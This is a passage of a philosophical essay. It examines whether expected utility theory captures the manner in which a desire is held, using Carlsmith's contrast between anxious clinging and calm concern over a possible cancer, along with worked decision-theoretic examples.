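# Is desire one-dimensional? Preference rankings and the different ways of holding a value

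## The standard model: preferences, utility and strength of desire

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices. Its standard version, expected utility theory, describes a person by what she believes about the world and how she ranks the ways it could turn out. Economists have used the theory both to describe what people do and to prescribe what they should do, while philosophers, according to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, have mostly used it to prescribe. In both uses, the theory represents her desires only by each outcome's place relative to the others, or at most its distance from them. Some philosophers doubt that this is enough, since people seem to differ in how they hold a desire as well as in how strong it is. In an example of Joe Carlsmith's, one person searches anxiously all night about a lump, while another books a doctor's appointment and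 moves on, though both may want equally to be free of cancer. Whether the model can capture this difference depends on exactly what the model includes.

### Desire, belief and action

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so. People say they want things, such as tea or a concert ticket, but this is usually shorthand. Someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and a certificate of ownership for a cup locked in a safe would not satisfy her, as Wolfgang Schwarz remarks in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Philosophers therefore tend to treat the object of a desire as a possible state of the world, such as her drinking tea, tomorrow staying dry or a tumour being benign.

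The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge to do so, find the thought of tea pleasant and its absence unpleasant, and notice her mind going back to it. On the most widely held theory of desire, only the tendency to act is essential. On the simplest version of that theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This implies that a wowho stutters desires to stutter, so defenders usually say instead that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Rival theories define desire in terms of pleasure, apparent goodness, attention or a kind of learning. The choice of theory matters here because, on the action-based theory, Nora's feelings and recurring thoughts merely accompany her desire, so anyone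 who starts from that theory has already put worry and urgency outside the desire itself.

The amended definition contains a simple form of the belief-desire account of action, on which people act as they do because they want something and believe that the action will help them get it. Suppose Janet wants a yellow mango. If she believes there is one in the fridge, she goes to the fridge, and if she believes there is none, she may go to the shop. Her behaviour changes with her belief while her desire stays the same. Many desires also depend on beliefs. A person wants a hammer because she wants to hang a picture and thinks a hammer will do it. Her desire for the hammer is derived, and if she wants the picture up for no further reason, that desire is basic. In one of Schwarz's exercises, somebody wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it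 again on hearing that there will be free beer. Her basic desires may not have changed. So when two people who seem to want the same thing behave differently, a difference in belief is always a possible explanation.

### From a ranking to numbers

Unlike a desire, a preference has two objects, because it consists in wanting one outcome more than another, all things considered. Theorists disagree about what this amounts to psychologically. Daniel Hausman holds that preferences in economics are judgements that one thing is better than another, all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes this, arguing partly that economics needs no such explicit definition. Revealed preference theory identifies preferences with choices or with dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists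 think of a preference as a judgement that explains choice. One good reason to distinguish preferences from choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. Someone who takes an apple because she wrongly believes that the banana beside it is made of wax has not shown that she prefers apples to bananas.

A preference ranking puts all the outcomes in one order, from most to least preferred, with ties where the person is indifferent. A utility function assigns numbers to the outcomes to represent that order. At this stage the numbers represent nothing more than the order. If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, Schwarz observes, 3, 2 and 1 will represent her ranking, and so will 100, 0 and −8. Economists call these numbers ordinal utilities. They are useless for weighing risks, because their averages mean nothing. Suppose one coin toss is between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another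 is between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first toss. If the best outcome is renumbered as 10, the order stays the same, but the second toss now averages 5 and comes out ahead.

Economists reached this bare ordering by abandoning richer measures of utility. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, he added the chance that the sensation would lead to more of its own kind, the chance that it would not lead to the opposite kind, and the number of people affected. But the legislator was to sum all of this into a single balance. Later economists still treated utility as a quantity of pleasure until Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto attacked the practice around 1900. Pareto argued that social scientists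 should confine themselves to comparisons, since nobody could measure the quantity accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes how John Hicks and Roy Allen sought in 1934 to remove magnitudes of utility from economics altogether, and how Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, with no reference to the mind. Expected utility theory, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, needs magnitudes, and by the early 1940s, as Moscati recounts, few economists still supported it. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern revived it by publishing, in 1944, a simpler form of an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had in 1926. The idea is that if people rank gambles as well as outcomes, the distances between outcomes can be worked out from the ranking.

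*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, illustrates the principle with a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To learn whether her preference for coffee over milk is stronger than her preference for tea over coffee, they suggest asking whether she would rather have coffee for certain or a glass that a coin toss will fill with tea or milk. If she takes the coffee, her preference for coffee over milk is the stronger one.

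Nearly everyone will rank health above a cancer that doctors find early and treat, and early-treated cancer above a cancer that they find late. This ranking doesn't determine how far the middle outcome is from either end. To measure that, we can imagine a person choosing between early-treated cancer for certain and a gamble that yields health with some probability and late-found cancer otherwise. With a 99% chance of health she might well take the gamble, with a 1% chance she would surely refuse it, and at some probability in between she will find the two options equally good. Suppose that probability is 60%. If we set the utility of health at 100 and that of late-found cancer at 0, the gamble has a utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. Early-treated cancer is as good to her as the gamble, so its utility is also 60.

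The choice of 100 and 0 was arbitrary. If we assign 10 to health and −10 to late-found cancer, the same indifference gives early-treated cancer a value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. The ratio between the gaps stays the same. On both scales, the gap between health and early-treated cancer is two thirds of the gap between early-treated and late-found cancer (40 to 60 on one, 8 to 12 on the other). Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different zeros and degree sizes, but the larger of two temperature rises is the larger on both scales.

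We can use these utilities to work out what the person should do. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a symptom means cancer, and that a doctor would catch it early if she went now and late if she put it off. Going now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96, and putting it off has 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. She should go, unless the visit itself would lower her utility by more than six points. The 10% represents her belief, the three utilities represent her desires, and the expected utility calculation combines them. Ramsey, and later the statistician Leonard Savage, showed how to derive both degrees of belief and utilities from preferences that meet certain conditions.

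### The axioms and the theorem

All of this took for granted that a person values a gamble at the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Why should she? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer was that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions already ranks gambles as if she did. Textbooks usually state four conditions, or axioms. (The list in their own book is longer and names no separate axiom of independence.)

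Completeness means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is a demanding condition, because someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, yet not regard the two as equally bad.

Transitivity means that if a person finds one option at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then she finds the first at least as good as the third. The best-known argument for it is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less.

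Continuity means that if one option lies between two others in her ranking, some gamble between the other two is exactly as good to her as the middle one. In the cancer example, continuity was the assumption that a tipping point such as 60% exists. Many people object that no chance of death would be worth taking for ten dollars. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

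Independence means that if she finds one option at least as good as another, she still does when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. People's most famous violation of the axioms is of this one, in a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In one version, people choose between two options whose payouts depend on a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. Option one pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. Option two pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose option one. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to option two. Both options changed in the same way, so independence implies that people's preferences between them should stay the same. Those who switch often explain that going home with nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400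 for sure, and they are not obviously being foolish.

The theorem can now be put exactly. A person's preferences over gambles satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit: if u is one such function, every other has the form a·u + b, where a is a positive number. (In the cancer example a was 0.2 and b was −10.)

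Since the 1970s some philosophers, David Lewis among them, have taken expected utility theory to be a formal version of common-sense psychology, with the utility function standing for desire and the probabilities for belief. On this reading, the result measures how strongly a person desires each outcome. Moscati describes the reading as still in dispute, and the cancer example gives a reason for caution. Two people with arguably different psychologies might both settle on 60%, one because treatment seems to her a moderate burden and the other because she dreads staking her life on a gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw a version of this difficulty. They asked whether a person might like or dislike the mere act of taking a chance, and concluded that their axioms could not express such an attitude without contradiction. Doing so would require a more refined psychology than economics then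 had. They acknowledged that they had instead practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

### Two senses of "one-dimensional"

The complaint that this model makes desire one-dimensional can mean two things, which people often confuse. One is that the model describes each desire only by its object and strength, and leaves out any other feature, such as its manner of holding. A manner of holding is the way a person wants something, as distinct from what she wants and how much. The other complaint is that the model takes a single ranking of outcomes to settle everything about what a person values.

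A person with complex desires could still have a single preference ranking. Schwarz expects one for the standard reason that a person facing a decision has to make one choice. She cannot do one thing on moral grounds and another on emotional grounds, so her motives must somehow be weighed together. Even if psychologists found 23 factors inhibiting and reinforcing one another, a single utility function could represent their combined effect, though Schwarz grants that it would hide much interesting psychology. This is a good argument that a ranking of options exists, but it does not show that the ranking contains everything there is to know about what the person values, because different sets of motives could produce the same ranking.

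Conversely, a person's desires could have strength and no other feature, yet not give her a single complete ranking. Suppose the strengths lay on separate scales with no rate of exchange between them. She could then compare one monument with another and one species with another, but never a monument with a species. Von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed for something similar. They noted that a mathematical theory is still possible without the completeness axiom, with utility as a vector of several numbers instead of a single number, but they thought it less satisfactory and did not develop it.

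Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that one number per outcome is enough to represent preferences that already satisfy the axioms. It does not establish that desire is one-dimensional in either sense, because the states behind those preferences could have one magnitude or several. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's favourite comparison was with the theory of heat, which began with only the sense that one body feels warmer than another. Physicists eventually needed two numbers, temperature and quantity of heat, though it would have been reasonable to expect just one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded that nobody can tell in advance what form a measurement will finally take.

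### Whether desires or preferences are basic

In *Preferences vs. Desires*, Schulz (2015) asks whether conative states, the states that move people to act, are fundamentally desires, which are each directed at one object, or preferences, which are comparative.

Richard Chappell describes a problem with each answer in the blog post *Desires and Preferences* (2007). Suppose that desires come first, each with its own weight, and that preferring X to Y consists in having a weightier desire for X. Circular preferences would then be impossible, not merely irrational, because if A outweighs B and B outweighs C, C cannot outweigh A. Yet people do seem capable of them. A buyer might prefer one car to a second for its speed, the second to a third for its safety, and the third to the first for its looks. If preferences come first instead, it is easy to allow for circular ones, but hard to say how much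 a person wants any one thing by itself.

One of Chappell's readers objected that circular preferences might be mistakes. A person can sincerely report that Alan is taller than Bill, Bill than Claire and Claire than Alan, though no three heights fit the report, and she could be wrong about her own desires in the same way. Chappell answered that the proposal identified preferences with the actual relative strengths of desires, not with beliefs about them. Another reader suggested defining preference as a disposition to choose, with no fixed connection to strength of desire. This permits circular preferences, but it also lets people choose what they want less. Chappell thought this might even be an advantage, since it could explain weakness of will. Chappell guessed that neither desires nor preferences correspond exactly to anything in the brain, and that both are useful abstractions that break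 down in difficult cases.

Schulz argues that neither the structure of rational choice theory nor computational efficiency can settle whether preferences or desires are more basic. Von Neumann and Morgenstern begin with preferences and derive utilities from them, but a good starting point for measurement need not be the starting point in the mind. Schulz takes preferences to be basic because that makes certain patterns in people's decisions easier to explain. This is modest support, since a theory that began with desires might explain the same patterns with some additional assumptions.

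Whether desires or preferences are basic affects what "strength of desire" can mean. Schwarz describes a person with two basic desires, to be free from pain and to be admired, and gives the four combinations utilities: 5 for being admired without pain, 1 for being admired and in pain, 0 for neither pain nor admiration, and −5 for pain without admiration. Freedom from pain adds four points when she is admired and five when she is not, so these utilities don't give her desire for it a single strength. If desires are basic, there may be a further fact about her that determines how strong that desire is. If preferences are basic, there are only her comparisons between the combinations, and the strength of a single desire is at best a summary of them.

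Whether minds contain desires or only comparisons also affects how we can describe the way a value is held. If they contain desires, we can pick out one, such as the desire to be free of cancer, and ask whether it has any feature besides its strength. If they contain only comparisons, there is no single desire that could be held tightly or lightly. Someone who thinks the anxious and the calm person differ in more than strength must then locate the difference in how each makes the comparison, or in the feelings and habits of attention that accompany it.

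## The argument from anxious worry and calm concern

Carlsmith published the lump case in January 2021 in *On clinging*, a short and mainly practical essay. Spiritual teachers and therapists often tell people to let go or be at peace, which can sound like advice to care less about things that matter. A meditator who starts to worry about her mother's health, and then remembers that she is meant to be "non-attached", may wonder whether she is supposed not to mind if her mother dies. Carlsmith thought such advice had a better reading, which people miss partly because they think desire varies only in strength.

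### How clinging feels

On Carlsmith's reading, the thing to let go of is clinging, a kind of experience, or a cluster of related ones, that feels tight, clenched and narrow, and often somewhat desperate. A person who is clinging grabs at what she wants or pushes away what she fears. Carlsmith finds a good deal of clinging in jealousy, greed, bitterness, pettiness and anxiety. Clinging is always unpleasant, but the word is not just a label for states that people dislike or disapprove of. Carlsmith describes sadness and grief as painful yet open, and boredom, arrogance and contempt don't obviously involve clinging either.

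Clinging also makes it harder for people to weigh considerations, and they may act without having really chosen to. Certain decisions preoccupy them, especially when they are clinging in relation to both options. When the clinging stops, they feel relief, as if something had unhooked. Their circumstances may be unchanged, but they can now look at their options, however poor, without flinching.

Carlsmith contrasts clinging with caring in four pairs of cases. One person is jealous, and another hopes that her partner won't leave. One is bitter at the world because it rained on her event, and another is disappointed that it rained. One is preoccupied with whether she will get a certain job, and another aspires to find more engaging work. In the last pair, one person worries anxiously that the lump is cancer. The other acknowledges that it might be, and that this would be terrible, but she has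 done what she can for now and has other things to attend to.

Some of these pairs are better evidence than others. In the job case, one person wants a particular post and the other wants a better working life. A jealous person usually suspects something that a hopeful person doesn't. The rain case is the cleanest, because both people know that it rained and neither is estimating a risk, but they have little left to decide, so a theory of choice has little to explain. The lump case involves both uncertainty and decisions, which makes it the most relevant to decision theory but also the hardest to keep free of other differences.

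Carlsmith's central claim is that caring and clinging are separate dimensions. The more a person cares about something, the harder it may be for her not to cling to it, but in principle she could care to any degree without clinging at all. If the two are separate, it should also be possible for her to cling hard to something she cares little about. Pettiness, which is on Carlsmith's list, looks like an example.

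In an August 2021 interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *Utopia on earth and morality without guilt*, Carlsmith gave further examples. A meditator feels a pain in her knee, wonders whether she is doing permanent damage, and notices her mind contract. Ideally she grants that she might be hurting her knee, thinks this fairly unlikely, and goes back to her practice, still caring about her knee. A clinging parent calls constantly and stays up late searching the internet for what might be wrong with her child, while a wiser parent wants to know what is going on but accepts that she can't control all of it. Carlsmith added that these outward signs are not essential, and that what matters is how each attitude feels from the inside.

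### The argument in steps

Some people seem to find relief from worry while still facing the danger and thinking it as likely and as bad as ever. Their relief doesn't fit a formula that, according to *On clinging*, is easy to apply to a worried person: the belief that something is or might be true, plus the desire that it not be true, equals suffering. Anyone who accepts the formula can try to comfort her by changing either the belief or the desire. Telling her that it will surely be fine aims at comfort rather than truth, and she may trust the speaker less for it, since the speaker can't know. Persuading her that the outcome would not be so bad may be right if her presentation at work is going badly, but it is wrong if she may have cancer. Distraction is also possible, though Carlsmith regards it as only a superficial remedy.

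Carlsmith doesn't number the steps, but the argument can run as follows.

1. If a person's suffering over a possible cancer depends only on how likely she thinks it is and how strongly she wants not to have it, then her suffering can lessen only if her belief or the strength of her desire changes.
2. Some people come to suffer much less while both stay the same.
3. So their suffering depends on something else as well.
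4. The best explanation is that they now hold the same desire in a different manner, without clinging.
5. So an account of desire that mentions only its object and its strength leaves something out.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but it is a weak result because distraction alone refutes the formula. A person who forgets about the lump while watching a film suffers less during the film, and she still has her belief and her desire when it ends. Carlsmith needs a kind of relief that a person can have while thinking about the lump.

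More careful theories also explain emotions by beliefs and desires. In *The Belief–Desire Appraisal Theory of Emotion*, Bonard treats an emotion as a set of coordinated changes in feeling, bodily response and readiness to act, driven by rapid evaluations of how a situation bears on the person's concerns. These evaluations are operations on pairs of beliefs and desires. A theory of this form could perhaps accept step 3, since two people with the same belief and desire, or one person at different times, might perform the operation differently. Its defender could then attribute the difference to the evaluation, not the desire.

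This is also the main difficulty in moving from step 4 to step 5. The action-based theory already treats feelings as separate from the desire, so on that theory nothing is missing. Carlsmith has to say either that desire is more than a disposition to act, or that clinging changes the disposition.

Decision theorists have a further reason not to be troubled by the argument as it stands, since its premises are about suffering and their theory is about choice. Carlsmith's target is the view that desire "varies only in strength", or that a single ranking of outcomes determines it, or both, and suffering bears more directly on the first claim. The argument challenges the second claim only if the two people choose differently. They do in the lump case, where one spends the night searching the internet and the other doesn't. A preference theorist may answer that the ranking should include outcomes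 such as a night of dread, so the dispute is about why one person searches and the other doesn't.

### Four explanations of the lump case

Carlsmith remarks that someone who thinks of desire as one-dimensional will find it hard to see any difference between the two people except in their beliefs about the risk or how much they want to avoid cancer. But the anxious person might also have an additional desire or, as Carlsmith proposes, hold the same desire differently. We would expect something different from her under each of these four explanations.

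Suppose the two people differ only in their beliefs. The anxious one might think cancer more likely. In the cancer example, seeing the doctor promptly was worth six points to someone who put the chance of cancer at 10%, and it would be worth 18 to someone who put it at 30%. She might also believe that she could find something useful online, or that her doctor will miss something. If beliefs fully explain the difference, the two should give different answers when asked about these things, and the anxious one should calm down once they have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. Beliefs may explain some of the calm in Carlsmith's descriptions. The calm person has made an appointment and perhaps read a little about the risk, and believes she has done what she can. The meditator with the sore knee thinks serious damage unlikely.

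A difference in strength of desire would show up elsewhere in the anxious person's life. If she wants to be free of cancer more than the calm person does, she should be willing to give up more money, comfort and time for it, including in decisions she makes months later, when she is calm. She should also be at least as quick to do whatever protects her best. A stronger desire for health explains well why someone insists on an early appointment, but it doesn't explain well why she reads the same three web pages until dawn, especially if she then puts off calling the doctor.

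Perhaps, though, she wants something besides health. She may want to know, or to stop feeling afraid, or to be able to tell herself that she tried everything. Psychologists have proposed the first of these. Armitage (2024), in *The Nature of Worry(ing)*, mentions a theory by Koerner and Dugas on which people worry pathologically because they have an unusually low tolerance for uncertainty about the future. Miceli and Castelfranchi, whose account of anxiety Armitage discusses at length in a doctoral thesis, *The Nature and Rationality of Worry* (2024), hold that people seek knowledge about threats for its own sake as well as to act on it. They think that being certain the worst will happen relieves anxiety, though the anxiety may turn into fear. If this explanation is right, the anxious person should value a quick test result even if it couldn't affect her treatment, and a definite answer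 should end her searching even when it is bad. But other people also want to know and still go to bed, so one may ask why the desire keeps her up all night. If the answer is that she clings to it, we still have to explain the clinging.

The last factor is how she holds the value. If Carlsmith is right, her distress and her searching can subside while her estimate of the risk, and what she would give up to avoid cancer, stay the same, so she should still keep the appointment after she stops clinging to its outcome. While she is clinging, she may go on searching even though she thinks it pointless. Armitage describes this kind of worry. A traveller on the way to the airport worries that she has forgotten her passport, although she clearly remembers where in the suitcase she packed it and thinks she shouldn't be worrying. Armitage calls her worry weak-willed because worrying is something people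 do, and she is doing it against her better judgement. Her belief hardly explains the worry, and she may want the passport no more than any other passenger does.

More than one explanation may be true of the same person, and one difference may cause another. Armitage argues that worry can distort the worrier's beliefs through what she imagines, and can reinforce itself until it is out of all proportion. So even if the anxious person puts the chance of cancer higher, that would not show that her belief came before her worry. She may have started the evening at 10% and reached 30% by three in the morning because of how she was searching.

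One remark in *On clinging* favours the explanation from strength. Carlsmith observes that a person who is clinging sometimes seems to treat an outcome as "infinitely bad", or bad enough that she must avoid it no matter what, and that she then reasons poorly about how much to give up to avoid different risks. Treating an outcome as infinitely bad sounds like wanting to avoid it as strongly as possible. If clinging works this way, it is hardly independent of the strength of a desire.

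Carlsmith could reply that the person only acts for a while as if cancer were infinitely bad, and that this isn't her settled view. Armitage helps explain this with a distinction some philosophers draw between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as true. In one of Armitage's examples, a friend thinks a burglary is fairly unlikely but worries about it so much that he may decide to spend thousands of pounds on a security system. According to Armitage, the friend accepts, without good reason, that the threat is greater than he believes it to be. The all-night searcher might be doing the same. She would then have the same beliefs and settled desires as the calm person, but differ in what she treats as true while she worries. This account is close to Carlsmith's view but more specific, and it doesn't require clinging to feel any particular way.

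### What clinging might be for

Carlsmith guesses that people have this unpleasant habit because some part of the mind may judge a matter too important to leave to ordinary deliberation and take over, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove. This would explain the all-night search, though Carlsmith doubts that it covers every case. One reader of the essay suggested instead that part of a neural network is just keeping itself active. Carlsmith answered that the same might be true of pleasure or rationality, which plausibly have other functions too, so the question of why people worry this way would remain.

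The guess that clinging is an emergency override has some bearing on the lump case. High stakes would trigger such an override, which would explain why people find it harder not to cling to what they care about most. We would also expect clinging and strength of desire to rise together in most people most of the time, so anyone who wants to tell them apart would have to look for the exceptions.

Carlsmith also thinks that clinging largely explains which emotions people regard as vices. Greed seems bad and hope good, and bitterness seems worse than sadness. People who disapprove of wanting to live far beyond a normal lifespan may be objecting to the greed for life and terror of death that they assume must come with it. But someone could want a very long life in the same way that she wants more time with her daughter, and could fight death without desperation. This plausibly explains some disagreements,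 though it would be circular if "clinging" just meant "wanting in a way that seems bad". Carlsmith anticipates this objection and replies that clinging is a way of feeling that people can recognise without judging it. The explanation is still partial, since cruelty and contempt are vices that, by Carlsmith's own account, need not involve clinging.

### Whether calm is the better manner

The calm person has done well in every comparison so far, but Charlie Kurth, a philosopher of emotion, gives reasons to doubt that she always should. *The Anxious Mind* (Kurth, 2018) opposes a long tradition, both Western and Eastern, which holds that a virtuous person has a tranquil mind. Kurth understands anxiety as an unpleasant response to problematic uncertainty that alerts people to a possible threat and prompts them to take care, gather information and think again. In moderate amounts, it curbs overconfidence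 and the tendency to act automatically.

The neurosurgeon Henry Marsh has performed over 400 brain operations and still gets anxious. When he is deciding whether to cut away more of a tumour and risk damaging healthy tissue, he treats growing anxiety as the signal to stop. John Woolman, an eighteenth-century opponent of slavery, felt uneasy when his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it, but his unease grew until he told his employer and the buyer that he thought slave-keeping inconsistent with Christianity. Kurth also imagines someone who must decide whether to move their mother, who has Alzheimer's disease, into a nursing home when she has always been terrified of such places. Anxiety may lead them to look for a better arrangement. Kurth thinks the anxiety is admirable as well as useful because it shows that they grasp how much is at stake and how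 easy it would be to choose wrongly, whereas someone who felt no unease would seem disturbingly detached.

Kurth admits that anxiety can paralyse people, and cites a review which found that it mostly harms performance when others are evaluating them. Kurth is defending milder anxiety, which Kurth takes to be more common, so it is hard to say how far Kurth and Carlsmith disagree. Marsh's anxiety guides a decision, whereas clinging, as Carlsmith describes it, makes decisions harder. If these are different states, a person can be anxious without clinging, and "anxious" is the wrong word for the all-night searcher's problem. If they are the same state at different intensities, a little clinging is sometimes good. The nursing-home case is the more serious challenge, because Kurth denies there that someone could be wholly untroubled and still care as she should. Carlsmith could answer that sorrow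 and close attention would show her concern just as well. It is not obvious that unease adds anything to these but discomfort, unless she needed it to pay such close attention.

Armitage asks when worry is rational. On this account, worrying is a kind of reasoning that anxiety prompts. Some of it is practical, about how to avoid a threat or prepare for it, and some is only about whether the threat is real, as when a person with an ache in her chest tries to work out if she is ill. A person's worry rests on the beliefs that the event would have bad consequences for her, that it is likely enough to take seriously, and that she doesn't have enough information to know whether it will happen. The first two beliefs make up her appraisal of the threat. She worries rationally only if all these beliefs are justified and the intensity of her worry, meaning how acute her anxiety is and how much of her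 attention it takes up, is in proportion to the appraisal.

Armitage applies this to a patient whose doctor has ordered a test for a rare but serious condition. She can judge how bad the condition would be and roughly how likely it is, but she won't know whether she has it until the result arrives. She would reasonably worry more about a life-threatening condition than about one with mild symptoms. Armitage also rejects the common advice not to worry about what one can't change. That advice implies that people shouldn't worry about a relative just diagnosed with cancer, which Armitage finds wildly implausible. Even when nothing can be done, worry may help people prepare emotionally.

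Armitage holds that it is irrational to worry either too much or too little, given one's own appraisal of a threat. If so, it is irrational to regard cancer as both terrible and fairly likely and feel no worry at all. This somewhat challenges Carlsmith's admiring picture of the calm person, who moves on partly because she has done what she can. But Armitage's argument is more convincing about too much worry than too little. The friend who worries too much about burglary treats it as a bigger threat than he thinks it is, but the person who books an appointment and gets on with her day isn't treating cancer as a smaller threat than she thinks it is, because she has acted on it. Her calm would count against her only if it led her to miss something, such as a second symptom.

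Carlsmith's recommendation is more modest than the contrast between the two people suggests. *On clinging* offers a rule of thumb from his own experience, that his mind rarely clings too little, and allows that clinging may have its uses. In the interview with Clearer Thinking, he recommended a kind of respect for clinging and gave two reasons for letting go of it. Clinging makes people and those around them suffer, and people often act more skilfully without it. The second reason is a claim about what usually happens, and it will have exceptions, as Kurth's surgeon illustrates.

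### What introspection on cases can establish

Carlsmith argues by dissociation, inferring that one thing is distinct from others because it changes while they stay fixed. The argument depends on whether the others do stay fixed, and in the lump case they do because Carlsmith describes it that way. Most readers will find the description easy to accept, and will probably remember a similar night of their own. This is some evidence that people recognise a difference that the words "belief" and "strength" don't capture for them, but not that any actual pair of people, one frantic and one calm, had the same beliefs and wanted the same thing equally.

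It is not even clear what it would mean for two people to want health equally. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method can measure a person's aversion to late-found cancer relative to her other preferences, but it can't show that she wants health as much as someone else does, because the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary. The argument is therefore stronger when it is about one person before and after she lets go. Carlsmith relies on this version in describing the relief of ceasing to cling. But the person would have to compare her present state with a remembered one, and small changes in belief are easy to overlook. Someone who feels better at breakfast may sincerely but mistakenly report that her estimate of the chance of cancer hasn't changed since midnight.

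Clinging may be hard to observe. A reader of *On clinging* suggested that people in such states don't experience their emotion as an emotion, because it simply convinces them. Carlsmith agreed that clinging is often a lens that people look through without noticing. If so, they will under-report it at the time and may recognise it only when it has gone. Carlsmith also insisted in the interview that the inner feel is what counts, which makes clinging even harder to observe. Someone who sees a parent telephone her child five times a day can't be sure that she is clinging.

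Armitage has similar doubts about intuitions about when people ought to worry. Popular wisdom holds both that worrying gets you nowhere and that you shouldn't worry if you can't do anything about it, and the second saying suggests that worry does sometimes help. Intuitions also vary from person to person. An insecure person may think it reasonable to worry about what her colleagues think of her, while a more confident friend finds it absurd. The same doubt applies to Kurth's judgement that the untroubled child is disturbingly detached and to Carlsmith's preference for the calm person with the lump.

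A better test would ask people how large they think the risk is, and what they would give up to reduce it, both while they are anxious and after they have calmed down. If their answers stayed the same while their distress and searching fell, the change would be hard to explain by a difference in belief or in strength of desire. An additional desire could still explain it, and ruling that out would require testing whether all they had wanted was a definite answer, good or bad.

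## What a single ranking can and cannot express

### What a night of searching is worth

Under expected utility theory, the person who searches all night is right to do so if searching and then deciding has a higher expected utility than deciding now. I. J. Good proved in 1967, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that someone who maximises expected utility will always look at free evidence that may bear on her decision. She can't expect to lose by looking, since she can still do whatever she would have done anyway. But Good's result doesn't settle whether to search all night, because a night of searching isn't free.

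In the cancer example, health had a utility of 100, early-treated cancer 60 and late-found cancer 0, and the person thought she had a 10% chance of cancer. Suppose the time and discomfort of seeing the doctor lower her utility by one point. If p is the probability of cancer, going has an expected utility of 99 − 40p, and putting it off has 100 − 100p. Going is better whenever p is above about 1.7%. At 10% she should go, and her expected utility is 95.

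Suppose she searches the internet first, and what she reads is equally likely to raise her estimate to 15% or lower it to 5%. (The two have to average 10%, or she should have changed her estimate already.) Going is worth 93 at 15% and 97 at 5%, which averages 95, the same as before. She keeps the appointment either way, so the information is worth nothing to her. If losing a night's sleep takes away two points, she ends up with 93. If late-found cancer were ten times as bad, she would have more reason to keep the appointment but still no reason to stay up searching. This counts against explaining the search by the strength of her desire for health.

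A page that could change her plans would be worth something. If it would bring her estimate to either 1% or 19%, she should cancel the appointment at 1%, for 99 points instead of 98.6, and keep it at 19%, for 91.4. The average is 95.2, so the page is worth a fifth of a point. This fits the calm person, who reads a little about the risk and then stops.

A preference theorist could explain the all-night search by saying that the searcher falsely believes the next page could change everything. That is true of some searchers, but others would admit at any point in the night that nothing they read will matter before the appointment. The theorist could call these people irrational. Carlsmith might well agree, but their behaviour would still need explaining, and clinging is one possible explanation. Or the theorist could add something to the outcomes, such as the relief of having looked, much as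 some economists let utility depend on anxiety. If the searcher gains three points from relief and loses two from missed sleep, searching maximises her expected utility. Many people feel worse the longer they search, however, so the theorist must then say that they keep expecting a relief that doesn't come, which is again a false belief.

### The preference theorist's dilemma

Adding an outcome is one application of a general argument against treating the way a person holds a value as something extra to their ranking. If two ways of holding a value would lead people to choose differently in some possible situation, a finer ranking can express the difference. For example, one person ranks a night of searching above a night of sleep, and the other ranks it below. If the two ways would never lead to different choices, there is no more reason to include the difference in a theory of choice than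 to include people's eye colour.

This is a good defence of decision theory as a theory of choice, but a poor defence of the claim that desire varies only in strength. Theorists who say that the difference never affects choice accept that there is a difference and that the ranking omits it. Theorists who put it into the ranking record that the anxious person chooses to search, but not why. She might be searching out of curiosity, out of habit or because she can't stop.

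The argument also relies on the theorist's freedom to describe outcomes as finely as she likes. How much of that freedom is legitimate?

### Redescribing outcomes

The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who takes the medium slice of cake when there is also a small and a large one, but takes the small slice when there are only a small and a medium one. No single ranking of the three slices can produce both choices. But perhaps the guest is avoiding the largest slice out of politeness. If we describe the options as "the largest slice" and "the next-to-largest slice", she chose the next-to-largest both times.

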